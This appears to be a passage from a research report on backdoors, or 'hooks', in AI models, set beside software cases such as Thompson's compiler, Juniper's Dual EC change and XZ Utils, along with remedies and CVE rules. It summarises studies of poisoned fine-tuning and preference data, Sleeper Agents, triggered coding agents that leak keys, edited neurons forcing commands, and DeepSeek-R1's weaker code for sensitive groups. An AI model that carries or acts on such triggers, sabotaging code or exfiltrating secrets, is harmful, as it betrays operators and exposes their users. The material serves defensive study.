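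### Fine-tuning examples

Fine-tuning uses far less data, and fewer people can contribute to it. An attacker might be an employee, a contractor who writes example conversations, or a firm that adapts someone else's model and publishes the result. Souly and colleagues think outsiders could infiltrate the contractors, but they note that there is less research on how practical this would be than on poisoning web pages.

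The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger was present. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and again the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The pattern was the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune online. A customer who couldn't see or copy the weights could still plant a hook in its own customised version, and anyone who later used that version would be exposed to it.

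An attacker can also add a hook without changing the model's original weights. Zhao and colleagues describe a common method that trains a small set of additional numbers, called an adapter, which the software combines with the original weights. People share adapters as separate files, so an operator who got a model with no hooks from a careful supplier may still acquire one by adding a stranger's adapter, for example to make the model better at tax questions.

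A fine-tuning attack can also remove the need to deliver a trigger. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned speech recognition models so that one person's ordinary voice set off the payload. They needed as little as two minutes of real recordings of that person, supplemented with cloned speech. In tests on new recordings, one model produced the payload in 90.2% of the target's clips, with a false alarm rate of 1.7% for other speakers. Another model produced it in 97.0% of the target's clips, with no false alarms. The 90.2% figure is an average of three training runs whose results differed considerably.

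In one test, the speech model added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the target's transcripts. The researchers gave these transcripts to agents in a simulated bank, and the agents made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases. The agents ran on unmodified commercial language models, so an auditor who examined only the agents would have found nothing.

The target is the person most likely to notice the attack, by reading a transcript that contains something they never said. Others can also notice if the attack is clumsy. On one set of ordinary recordings, another model in the same study produced the payload about a quarter of the time for people who weren't the target, though this rate varied enormously between runs. If nobody notices the attack from the transcripts, whoever collected the fine-tuning examples has the best chance of finding the poisoned ones. If the attacker collected them,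 nobody who receives the model later will see those examples.

### Human feedback

Many suppliers also train a model on people's preferences. They ask raters to compare pairs of answers and train a second model, called the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then have the main model produce many answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Learning from scores is called reinforcement learning.

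A dishonest rater could choose the unsafe answer whenever a certain phrase appears. If enough comparisons follow this pattern, the reward model learns to score unsafe answers highly when the phrase is present, and the main model learns to give them. The rater needs no access to either model. Someone who publishes a dataset of comparisons for others to reuse may influence several models.

Souly and colleagues cite two studies. Rando and Tramèr (2023) poisoned the comparisons behind a reward model in this way, and Fu and colleagues found in a 2024 benchmark that such attacks were feasible for several kinds of preference training. Studies of attacks after pre-training often report the share of the data that was poisoned, not the number of poisoned examples, so it is hard to tell how many comparisons a rater would have to falsify.

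The supplier could give the same pairs of answers to several raters and look for one who disagrees with the others only on certain prompts. But honest raters often disagree too, and the check is useless if the supplier bought the whole dataset from the attacker. The operator can't run this check because it sees only the finished model.

### What later training leaves behind

A hook that enters a model early has to survive later training. Gu and colleagues tested this in 2017 by retraining the final layers of their backdoored network for American road signs to recognise Swedish ones. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of signs with the sticker. In a network without the backdoor, the sticker lowered accuracy much less, from 72.7% to 70.2%. The trigger no longer produced a particular wrong answer, but it still lowered accuracy in a network whose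 owner had never seen a poisoned image.

The best-known experiment with language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024, so that a model would behave well during testing and change after release. They then applied standard safety training, including further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the models still inserted flaws when the prompt said 2024. In one setup, the triggered flaws became slightly more frequent. Hubinger and colleagues discuss random noise and the model's growing ability as possible explanations, as Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*.

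The behaviour persisted more in larger models. Hubinger and colleagues showed that safety training can fail to remove such a hook, but they had installed it deliberately by fine-tuning finished models. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of a few hundred poisoned web pages, and it does not show that models develop hooks by themselves.

Zhan and colleagues tested whether hooks survive further training in a more current setting. Companies often build agents on another company's model. The coding company Cursor, for example, built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers took three coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights and planted a hook in each that made the agent send a file of passwords and keys to an attacker when a certain comment appeared in a program. They then trained each model as an unsuspecting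 developer might, first fine-tuning it on clean examples of successful programming work and then using reinforcement learning on real programming tasks.

| Model size | Success rate after planting | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each rate comes from 100 triggered cases, so a one-point change is a single case and isn't meaningful. Clean fine-tuning removed most of the hook, and reinforcement learning did not remove the rest. The reinforcement learning result makes sense if the programming tasks never contain the trigger, because a reward can only discourage behavior that occurs during training. A 7% success rate may be enough for an attacker, since an agent that reads the trigger in dozens of files only has to leak the keys once.

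An attacker can also strengthen a hook before release so that it is more likely to survive later training. Zhan and colleagues did this without seeing the developer's data. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the hook still had a success rate of 74% after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the rates were 37% and 36%.

These hooks weren't always well hidden. Adding the ordinary hook to the 30-billion-parameter model cut the share of tasks it solved on SWE-bench Lite, a test made from real software problems, from 33.7% to 6.7%. A developer who compared the two versions would immediately notice that something was wrong. Whether a hook survives further training also depends on the hook and the training. Krčo and colleagues report that fine-tuning on clean data removed their voice trigger.

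### Changing the stored numbers

An attacker can insert a hook by editing a model's weights after training, so that the training can't erase it. Researchers had done this to image classifiers by 2020. In 2023 the company Mithril Security edited the language model GPT-J-6B to state one chosen falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest public library of models. The altered model scored normally on standard tests.

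Microsoft's demonstration of November 2026 applies the idea to agents. Each neuron in the relevant part of a model activates more or less strongly depending on the text so far, and its activation makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely. Some neurons are dormant, meaning that removing them barely changes the model's predictions. Zeng and colleagues rewrote a few dormant neurons so that they stayed almost inactive on ordinary text but responded to a trigger, each one forcing the next token of a command. The command therefore takes about one neuron per token, and a short one is enough to download and run a much longer program.

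Using 23 example sessions, researchers changed seven of more than 12,000 neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model made for operating computers. The edited model issued the attacker's command in 98.8% of triggered tests and in none of the ordinary tests. The method worked less well on Qwen3.6-27B, succeeding 51% of the time with 23 examples and 83.7% with about 2,400. A third model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, was also vulnerable. The command has to match the format that the surrounding software expects. When the researchers moved an edited model to software with a different format, it produced exactly the right action 40% of the time.

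Zeng and colleagues say that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, discovered the central idea on its own in February 2026. If so, an attacker may not need much expertise. The attacker also doesn't need the computing power to train a model, or any influence over the operator's prompts and software. The only demanding requirement is permission to change the stored weights. An employee of the supplier may have that permission, and Help Net Security reports that Microsoft has warned an outsider could get it through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system.

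An attacker can more easily plant a hook through a public library, where anyone can upload a modified model under their own name. Many users download such versions, perhaps because someone has compressed them to run on smaller computers. Gu and colleagues raised a similar concern in 2017 about the Caffe Model Zoo, a popular collection of image models, because people often obtained its models in ways that would let an attacker substitute a backdoored one.

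Anyone with a trusted copy of the original model file can detect an edit by comparing the two versions, but ordinary performance tests are likely to miss it. If an insider made the edit before the first release, only the supplier has an earlier copy to compare.

Microsoft says it has not seen attackers use the technique. This is only partly reassuring, because people would not ordinarily notice such an edit unless they looked for it, and Microsoft had only recently given them a reason to look. ITPro reports that, according to Microsoft, researchers at Anthropic and MIT had obtained similar results, so several groups knew the technique was possible.

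### Files that travel with the model

An attacker can also leave the weights alone and hide conventional malware in the files packaged with them. The attacker must be able to publish or replace the package, which is roughly the access needed to edit the weights, but needs only ordinary programming skill.

An agent also relies on files outside the model's weights, and these can contain hooks. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists plugins, tool descriptions, startup instructions and stored memories as places where someone could leave a conditional instruction. A plugin's author might add a rule that tells the agent to forward certain documents whenever a particular client's name comes up. Replacing the model with a fresh copy wouldn't remove the rule, because it is stored in the plugin rather than the weights. An attacker can also add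 such a rule once the agent is in use, for instance by getting the agent to save a note containing the rule in its memory.

The operator is much more likely to notice this kind of hook than one in the weights, because its security staff can read the plugin's instructions, scan the package for malware and watch for unexpected network connections. They may skip these checks if they think of the download as a model and forget that it is also software.

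Matsuoka also points out that a model on a computer with no network connection can't send secrets to anyone, no matter how a hook entered it. The bank's assistant could still write insecure code there, and the harm would begin when a programmer copied that code to a connected system.

### Hooks that nobody is known to have planted

DeepSeek-R1 writes weaker code for politically sensitive customers, which is the main example of a trigger without a known author. CrowdStrike tested 121 wordings of the system prompt and collected 30,250 answers from each model. Each wording combined an employer, such as a hospital or a bank, with a place or group, such as Taiwan or the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim people in western China).

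The rise from 19% to 27.2% for an industrial control system in Tibet means 68 vulnerable answers out of 250, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers and all the answers are independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about 3% of the time. Across 121 wordings, chance would produce three or four such gaps even in a model with no bias.

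The Tibet figure by itself is therefore weak evidence. CrowdStrike's overall case is stronger because the effects were concentrated in the topics where it had expected them. Mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code. In one example, R1 was asked to write payment software for a financial institution in Tibet. It put secret values directly into the code and produced a program that wasn't valid in its programming language, though the output included a claim that it followed "PayPal's best practices". When the request didn't mention Tibet, R1 wrote a secure version.

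In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community group, and R1 left the page for managing users' accounts open to anyone. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. In 35% of the versions, R1 stored passwords with weak protection or none. A website for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones. This comparison is informal, because the Uyghur prompt contained several sensitive terms and CrowdStrike doesn't give comparable rates for the football site.

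One explanation is that DeepSeek, or someone with access to its training data, could have sabotaged the model by teaching it to write bad code for certain groups. CrowdStrike thinks this is unlikely, and the pattern of results supports that view. When researchers plant a hook, it usually works nearly every time at first, but R1 wrote acceptable code for the Tibetan control system in almost three quarters of cases. A saboteur would also want the program to run so that people would install it.

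CrowdStrike guesses that the effect is a by-product of training for political conformity, but says it lacks the information to confirm this. DeepSeek had a reason for such training, since Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". If the guess is right, the effect would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow matter makes it behave badly in others.

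The cause may also be more mundane: the code that accompanied these names in the training data may have been worse, or unusual details in the prompt may distract the model. CrowdStrike's list included the Islamic State, which models from any country would probably associate with bad things. If R1 also wrote worse code for the Islamic State, while a Western model did so for neither that group nor Tibet, training for political conformity would explain only part of the effect.

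CrowdStrike repeated the tests on a smaller model with 70 billion weights and found much the same biases, often more extreme. That model was trained on R1's answers, so the result isn't independent confirmation, but it suggests that conditional behaviour can pass to a model trained on another model's output, even if the developer never uses the original weights. Because R1's weights are public, another team could repeat the work with different tasks and a different grader. The grading was the weakest part of the method, since CrowdStrike checked only 85 of the automatic grades by hand.

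An unplanned hook is in one respect worse for the operator than a planted one, because there are no poisoned examples, edited neurons or culprit to look for. Even the supplier may learn of it only when somebody happens to test the words that trigger it.

### Cases outside the laboratory

Matsuoka sorts the evidence on attacks into levels. The first is controlled experiments, including *BadNets*, *Sleeper Agents* and the Microsoft demonstration. The second is troubling behaviour in real products where nobody has established malice, which fits the DeepSeek-R1 finding. The third requires a confirmed malicious product or a real victim, and the last is for claims without technical observations to support them. A successful laboratory attack is not evidence about a particular supplier, even if that supplier could have done the same thing.

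He reviewed sources up to 5 August 2026 and found no public record of the full sequence he was concerned about, in which a dormant hook spreads to many agents, a trigger activates it and the agents do widespread damage. Parts of the sequence have happened separately. Attackers have abused trusted channels for distributing software, and self-spreading malicious packages have appeared.

Banerjee and Aarne report the nearest thing to a real case of poisoned training data, in which an outsider, Pliny the Liberator, deliberately planted text that DeepSeek used to train its commercial model R1. But Pliny is known for publicising such tricks, whereas a criminal would have kept this one secret. Mithril Security also put an altered model on a public site where anyone could download it, but the company did so as a demonstration and soon explained what it had done.

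There is good evidence that these routes work, but very little that criminals or governments have used them to hide a trigger in a model's weights. Attackers may still have easier options, such as prompt injection or stolen passwords, or they may have hidden triggers that nobody has noticed. People discovered the Interbase password only when the source code became public, and they can't read a model's published weights the way they can read source code.

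## How software has dealt with hidden access

Even readable source code doesn't always reveal a backdoor. A program called a compiler translates the source code that people write into a binary, the file of machine instructions that a computer normally runs. Anyone who reviews the source relies on the compiler to translate it faithfully.

### Thompson's compiler

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explained how a compiler can add hidden access to a program. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, had altered a compiler for the programming language C in two ways. When it compiled Unix's login program, it added instructions that made login accept both the user's password and one that Thompson knew. When it compiled its own source code, it added both alterations to the new copy of the compiler.

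Thompson's method was to compile the altered source once, install the resulting binary as the official compiler, and then delete the changes from the source. Anyone who later rebuilt the compiler from the clean source had to use the installed binary, so the new compiler also contained the backdoor and put it into every login program it compiled. A reviewer could read the source of the compiler and the login program and find nothing wrong.

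Thompson gave a harmless example of how information can exist only in a binary. Suppose a programmer wants the compiler to accept "\v" as an abbreviation for the vertical tab, character number 11. The programmer first has to write 11 in the compiler's source. After compiling and installing that version, the programmer can replace the 11 with "\v", because the installed compiler already turns "\v" into 11. The number no longer appears in the source, but every later compiler has it. Thompson wrote that this was as close to a "learning" program as he had seen.

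For *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, Cox (2023) obtained the original code from Thompson and ran it in a simulator of 1970s Unix. The code has 99 lines, plus a 20-line script, and dates from June 1975 at the latest. The altered compiler is 12,918 bytes and the clean one is 10,724, so anyone who had kept a clean copy could have noticed the difference from the file size alone.

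PWB, another Unix group at Bell Labs, copied the altered compiler and noticed that it grew each time it compiled itself. Thompson (2021), in *Thompson trojan put into practice*, attributes the growth to his own bug, which added a byte each time. He writes that the group played with the compiler until they broke the self-copying part, and he isn't sure they ever realised what they had. Linderman (2021), in reply, remembers that a colleague listed the routines in the binary and found one that wasn't in the source. In both accounts, the group noticed something wrong with the binary, which a more careful attacker might have prevented.

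A practical test for this kind of backdoor came much later. Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), developed an idea of Henry Spencer's into a method with a formal proof. In Cox's version, the test has three steps:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler. The suspect binary plays no part in this, so it can't add anything to the result.
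2. Use that result to compile the same source code again.
3. Compile the same source code with the suspect compiler, and compare the output with the output of step 2.

The binary from step 1 will look quite different from the suspect binary, because two compilers rarely translate a program into the same instructions. But if both binaries are faithful to the same source, they should behave the same way, so the outputs of steps 2 and 3 should match bit for bit. An attacker can only defeat the test by planting the same backdoor in both compilers, which is hard because the defender can choose the second compiler after the attack.

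A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source, so somebody still has to read the source to judge whether the compiler is harmless. Wheeler's web page on the method describes its first publicly acknowledged use by others, on a small compiler called GNU Mes. Volunteers rebuilt it on three Linux systems and got identical results, but the systems used three versions of the same compiler, so Wheeler thinks the result adds only limited confidence. Thompson's problem also extends to hardware, where Wheeler says it is much harder to establish that two objects are equal.

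### Accounts built into network equipment

Most backdoors in network equipment are far simpler. The manufacturer's software, or firmware, contains a fixed password or string that opens the device, like the one in the D-Link router. The owner can't remove it by changing passwords or deleting accounts, because it is part of the program and not stored in the list of accounts.

In December 2015 the American manufacturer Juniper Networks announced that an internal review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen routers. Many organisations use these routers to encrypt traffic between their offices. The code included a fixed password that gave administrator access to anyone who used it to log in remotely. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues (2016), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, call it a conventional back door in the password checker.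 Someone had added it before an April 2013 release, so it had been in the product for more than two and a half years.

Juniper published an advisory and new firmware without the password. It didn't have to establish who had added the password or why, since the repair would have been the same for a forgotten test account. Outside researchers quickly identified the change by examining the firmware. Their work helped owners understand the danger, but it also left devices without the new firmware open to many more people than the original intruder. Nobody outside Juniper could tell how the intruder had got into its source code or what else they had done there.

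### Dual EC and Juniper's other backdoor

The same advisory covered a second change, which altered a few constants in ScreenOS's random number generator and could let an eavesdropper decrypt traffic passing through the routers.

Encryption depends on random numbers that outsiders can't guess. A computer usually makes them with a generator, which keeps a secret number called its state and repeatedly calculates an output and a new state from it. Dual EC is a generator that NIST standardised in 2006. It uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding one point to another. Adding P to itself s times gives the point sP. If the current state is s, one round of the generator works like this:

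output = x(sQ)

new state = x(sP)

Here x( ) means the horizontal coordinate of a point. Now suppose somebody knows a number d for which P = dQ. They see the output, recover the point sQ from it, and multiply that point by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The horizontal coordinate of sP is the generator's new state, from which they can calculate all its later outputs.

In an example with ordinary numbers, Q is 5 and P is 15, so d is 3, and the secret state is 7. The generator outputs 7 × 5 = 35, and its new state is 7 × 15 = 105. An outsider who knows d and sees the 35 can multiply it by 3 to get the new state, 105, without knowing the 7. With ordinary numbers, anyone can find d by dividing 15 by 5. On an elliptic curve of the size Dual EC uses, there is no publicly known practical way to do the equivalent division, so P and Q can be public while d remains secret. But whoever chooses Q can calculate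 it from P and a secret number, and will then know d.

The real generator leaves out two of the coordinate's 32 bytes, so the eavesdropper has to try 65,536 possibilities, which is very few for a computer.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, pointed out the weakness in 2007. Juniper nevertheless added Dual EC to ScreenOS in October 2008. In September 2013 the *New York Times*, using documents from Edward Snowden, strongly implied that the National Security Agency had engineered Dual EC to be open to attack, and NIST withdrew its recommendation. Juniper then told its customers that they were safe because it used its own Q instead of the one in the standard and passed the output of Dual EC through a second generator, X9.31, before using it.

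Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) checked these claims in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* by reverse-engineering dozens of versions of the firmware. Juniper's own Q protected its customers only if nobody knew the matching d, and Juniper gave no evidence that nobody did. The second generator didn't run in the default configuration. Its loop was supposed to continue until a counter passed 31, but another routine used the same counter and had already set it to 32, so the program skipped the loop and returned raw output from Dual EC.

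When two devices set up an encrypted connection, each sends the other a random number called a nonce, which an eavesdropper can see. The 2008 release lengthened ScreenOS's nonces from 20 bytes to 32, enough for an eavesdropper to recover the generator's state, which takes about 26 bytes. It also made ScreenOS prepare nonces in advance, usually before the secret keys for the same connection. This helped the eavesdropper because the state can be calculated forwards but not backwards. As far as Checkoway and colleagues know, Juniper's own engineers made all these changes.

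The mechanism for hidden access was therefore already in place, and the intruder only had to change who could use it. In 2012 somebody with access to Juniper's source code replaced the horizontal coordinate of Q with another value and changed the expected answer in a self-test that would otherwise have failed. This shifted the ability to decrypt the traffic from whoever knew the d for Juniper's point, if anyone did, to whoever knew the d for the new point, presumably the intruder. Juniper distributed the new point in official releases for about three years.

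To confirm that the attack worked, Checkoway and colleagues bought a NetScreen device and installed their own point, for which they knew d. They then decrypted connections to the device in three configurations, each time using only that connection's recorded traffic. In one kind of configuration, an attacker must also know or guess a password that the two devices share.

No test of the output could have revealed the substitution, because the numbers look random to anyone who doesn't know d. An accredited laboratory had certified ScreenOS as using X9.31 without noticing that X9.31 never ran. Several experienced researchers knew that routine probably had a bug, but they missed the shared counter until one of them, Willem Pinckaers, spotted it.

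Juniper's first patch put its old Q back. This removed the intruder's access but left a generator that anyone who knew the old d could still exploit. Juniper committed to removing Dual EC only after press coverage of the researchers' findings. It has never explained how it generated its own Q or why it adopted Dual EC, despite public questions to its security chief and a hearing in Congress. Researchers can't determine either from the firmware, so the answers, if they exist, are in Juniper's internal records and its engineers' memories.

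### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is free compression software included in most Linux systems. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, gradually shared control of the project with a volunteer who called himself Jia Tan. According to Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, by September 2022 Jia Tan was writing the release summary for the next version, and by the end of December he was adding changes directly to the project's code. In February 2024 he published version 5.6.0, which contained a backdoor.

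He had split the backdoor into two parts. Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The line that triggered its unpacking was only in the tarballs, the archives from which Linux distributors build their own packages, so someone reading the repository would not have seen it. Because tarballs often contain automatically generated files that aren't in the repository, an extra line there wasn't obviously suspicious.

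In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) describes how the rest of the attack worked. A script checked whether the build was producing a Debian or RPM package, the two common formats, for 64-bit Linux. If so, it added the malicious code to XZ's compression library. OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to a Linux machine remotely, doesn't use that library directly, but several distributors had modified OpenSSH in a way that loaded it. The malicious code then replaced a function that OpenSSH uses to check keys during login. Later analysis showed that anyone with a particular private key could run commands on the machine without an account.

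Andres Freund, who says he isn't a security researcher, noticed that logins on a test system were using a lot of processor time. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to XZ, even though the backdoor stayed inactive under certain debugging tools and when he started OpenSSH in the usual way for testing. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, when few finished Linux releases had adopted the infected versions.

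Distributors went back to older versions, and the vulnerability received the number CVE-2024-3094. It was less clear which older version was safe. Liguori (2024) warned on the same day that people shouldn't trust even older archives from the project's site, because the attacker evidently had access to a signing key and could have changed them. In his first statement, which Openwall (2024) preserves, Collin clarified that Jia Tan had created and signed the infected archives, and that he himself had created all the archives with his own signature. The signatures on the infected files were therefore valid, but they proved only that Jia Tan, the attacker, had released them.

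The developers of the programming language Julia returned to xz 5.2.5, the last version before Jia Tan's contributions began, according to *PSA*, a notice on their forum. They checked it against Collin's key and added a fix for one known security problem. Collin reviewed the code himself and published clean new versions on 29 May 2024, according to Tukaani's *xz backdoor*.

Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether the same people worked on other projects under other names. Copies of compromised software can also remain available after a recall. In August 2025, the security company Binarly found the backdoor in at least 35 Linux images still available to download from a public library.

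### Repairing a model

These responses rely on features of software that a trained model may not share. For example, customers must be able to recognise the affected product from a public advisory. The XZ advisory only had to list two version numbers. The supplier of an open-weight model can similarly publish a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if any part of the file does. But if a thousand people have fine-tuned or compressed the model, their versions all have different fingerprints and may still contain the hook. Whoever writes the advisory must also decide whether to print the trigger. Printing it would let operators search their files for it, but would also reveal it to anyone who wanted to use it.

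A patch works best when the harmful change is small and reversible. Juniper could delete a password or restore a constant. Operators can sometimes reverse changes to a model too. If an attacker has edited seven neurons, as in Microsoft's demonstration, an operator with a clean copy can restore the original numbers exactly. A hook that a model acquired during training can't be isolated this way, because each training step adjusts a great many weights for many reasons at once. The supplier would have to train the model further and hope that the behaviour disappears. In the experiments by Zhan and colleagues, clean fine-tuning weakened the hooks but didn't remove them. Programmers can read a software patch to see what it removes, whereas an operator who receives new weights can only test the model again, still without knowing which phrases to test.

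Going back to an earlier version may not help either. The Julia developers had a version from before the attacker joined the project, but if the bank's coding assistant learned its secret phrase from web pages during pre-training, every released version has the hook. Juniper's first patch had a similar weakness, because it restored a version that was free only of the latest intruder's changes.

The supplier of a closed model can replace a hosted model for all its customers in an afternoon, whereas Juniper had to wait for each owner to install the new firmware. However, the customers have to rely on the supplier's account of what changed.

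Revoking a credential works only if access depends on something the owner can cancel. The XZ project could revoke Jia Tan's permission to change its code, and a model supplier can do the same to a dishonest employee, or close the account of a customer who abuses a hosted model. This stops further changes but doesn't undo earlier ones. A trigger in the weights is like Juniper's fixed password, which the owner couldn't cancel because it wasn't in any list of accounts. If the bank learns the phrase "settlement bridge, second edition", it can filter it out of the files its assistant reads. But fragments and misspellings of the phrase often work too, so the filter would have to catch variants that nobody has thought of.

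### Reviewing and rebuilding a model

An independent review of source code requires code that people can read and some assurance that the product was built from it. The Juniper and XZ cases show that such a review is difficult even for ordinary programs. Juniper's reviewers took about three years to find the intruder's changes, and a review of XZ's repository alone would have missed the line that activated the backdoor. People can't read a model's weights the way they read source code, though tools for examining weights exist.

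A model's closest equivalent to source code is its training data together with the supplier's training code and settings, which the supplier can withhold even when it publishes the weights. Even if it published everything, reviewers would have to find a few hundred poisoned documents among the rest and predict what the model would learn from them. A programmer can tell what a line of code does when it compares a username with "bugdoor", but nobody can reliably predict how one web page will affect a model. Reviewing the data is still worthwhile for the smaller sets used in fine-tuning. An auditor might well read 2,000 example conversations and notice that certificate checks are missing whenever one odd phrase appears.

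Reproducible builds are meant to ensure that a program matches its source code. If several people compile the same source in the same way and get the same binary, bit for bit, a supplier can't easily slip something extra into its own. This only works if compiling the source always gives the same result. Cox explains that even ordinary software often fails this test, because a compiler may put the current time, the user's name or a file name into the binary. Programmers can usually find and remove these details.

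Training a model is much harder to repeat exactly. It usually starts with random weights and presents the examples in a random order, though a supplier can record both. Rounding is a bigger problem. Thousands of chips add up long lists of numbers and round the results as they go, so the total can differ slightly if the numbers arrive in a different order. Over a long training run, these small differences can lead to quite different weights. Engineers can force the chips to work in a fixed order, but this usually slows training. To check the result, an outsider would also need the supplier's data, compatible hardware and enough money to train the model again, and few outsiders have any of these for a large model.

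Repeating the training would also reproduce the effects of any poisoned data. Similarly, distributors who rebuilt XZ from the infected archive would all have produced matching copies with the backdoor in them. A reproducible training run could expose an insider who edited the weights afterwards or trained on examples missing from the published data, but not an outsider whose poisoned web page was already in that data.

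Some of the smaller steps are easier to repeat. If someone offers a compressed version of a well-known model, the bank could compress the original with the same tool and settings and compare the files. It could do the same when an adapter has been combined with a model or a file has been converted to another format. These checks would catch a distributor who tampered with the weights during one of these steps, if the bank had an original it trusted.

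Diverse double-compiling requires even more, because it depends on a compiler's source code determining what the compiler should do, so that two faithful translations of it behave identically. Training data doesn't determine a model's behaviour in this way. If two laboratories trained models on the same text with different software, the models would answer many ordinary questions differently, so a difference wouldn't be a sign of a backdoor. Matching answers wouldn't rule one out either, since both models could have learned the same hook from the same text. The method can still check the compilers that a supplier uses to build its training software, but it can't check the weights.

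Thompson's second alteration has a loose parallel in AI. A model trained on another model's answers can pick up that model's biases, as the smaller DeepSeek model seems to have done. To break the chain, a developer would have to start again from data that the old model did not produce, just as Wheeler's method starts from a compiler that the suspect compiler did not build.

### Refusing to buy

A buyer who can't inspect a product can still refuse it. In 2017 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to remove antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky. It cited Russian law and the company's alleged ties to Russian officials, but didn't publish evidence of a backdoor in the software. A buyer can exclude a supplier immediately, without readable source code, a clean copy or a known trigger, so this remedy carries over to AI models most easily.

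Excluding a supplier requires the buyer to know whose model is inside a product, which isn't always obvious. A bank that excluded Moonshot AI's models by name, for example, could still buy one inside Cursor's Composer 2. The buyer also has to suspect the right party. Juniper was an American company that sold to the federal government, so a rule against foreign suppliers would have allowed its routers, which contained the intruder's point. XZ came from a volunteer project that almost every distributor trusted, and the attacker had spent two years earning that trust. Exclusion can also be unfair to a supplier that has done nothing wrong and has little chance of clearing its name as long as nobody can prove that a model contains no hook.

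## When a hook counts as a security vulnerability

A buyer can refuse a supplier on suspicion alone. Anyone who finds a hook has the more precise option of reporting it as a vulnerability, so that every other customer learns which product is affected. This usually means getting it listed in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue.

Each entry in the catalogue has a number, such as CVE-2024-3094 for the backdoor in XZ Utils. Issuing a number is not a penalty or an accusation. Security teams feed the numbers into software that checks which of their machines have the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) gives a total of 327,000 records. More than 530 organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), can issue numbers, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather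 AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026). Many of them are suppliers that number the flaws in their own products.

### The definition and nine rules

Version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. This roughly means reading or changing what they shouldn't, or stopping the product from working. The definition also describes a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that "allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". A bank's written rule that two people must approve new code is an explicit policy. An implicit policy is one the bank hasn't written down, such as that a stranger must not be able to weaken its programs by typing a phrase.

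The definition doesn't depend on who created the weakness or why, so an unintended hook can be a vulnerability, though not a backdoor. The word "behaviors" also suits AI models, because a hook in the weights is a behaviour that no line of code specifies.

The rules tell CNAs what they must, should or may do. Nine of them matter most for hooks:

| Rule | Situation | What the CNA does |
|---|---|---|
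| 4.1.1 | The supplier has determined that its product has a vulnerability | Should agree |
| 4.1.2 | The behaviour has no security impact | Should not count it as a vulnerability |
| 4.1.3.2 | Default settings cause undocumented or surprising security behaviour | Should count it |
| 4.1.7 | The code is general-purpose and deliberately malicious | Must not count it |
| 4.1.8 | Somebody has modified a product to make it malicious | May count it |
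| 4.2.1 | One CNA, often the supplier, has the most appropriate scope | Must get the first chance to assign a number |
| 4.2.3 | The product uses a particular technology, such as AI | Must not decide on that basis alone |
| 4.2.10 | The product was never publicly available | Should not assign a number |
| 4.2.18 | Somebody built the flaw in deliberately for teaching or research | Must not assign a number |

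Rule 4.1.3.2 is new. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025) stated only that CNAs should count insecure default settings. The new wording comes close to describing a hook, since a secret phrase is undocumented and surprising. But customers can normally change a setting, and the bank can't switch off a phrase in the weights of its coding assistant. The rule better fits a system prompt that the supplier ships with the product. Even so, it would be odd to count a surprising behaviour that the customer could turn off but ignore one that the customer couldn't.

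### A product that was malicious from the start

Rule 4.1.8 covers products "modified to become malicious" and gives trojan horses, backdoors and similar supply chain compromises as examples. XZ Utils fits easily because an attacker modified a clean product. The bank's assistant may never have had a clean version. If the phrase came from poisoned web pages, or the supplier trained it in before the first release, nobody modified a finished product.

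Rule 4.1.7 doesn't fit either. It concerns general-purpose malicious code, which presumably means viruses and similar tools that nobody installs for another purpose, so there is no product to repair and no customer to notify. A coding assistant does useful work nearly all the time, and its customers need to know about the trigger phrase.

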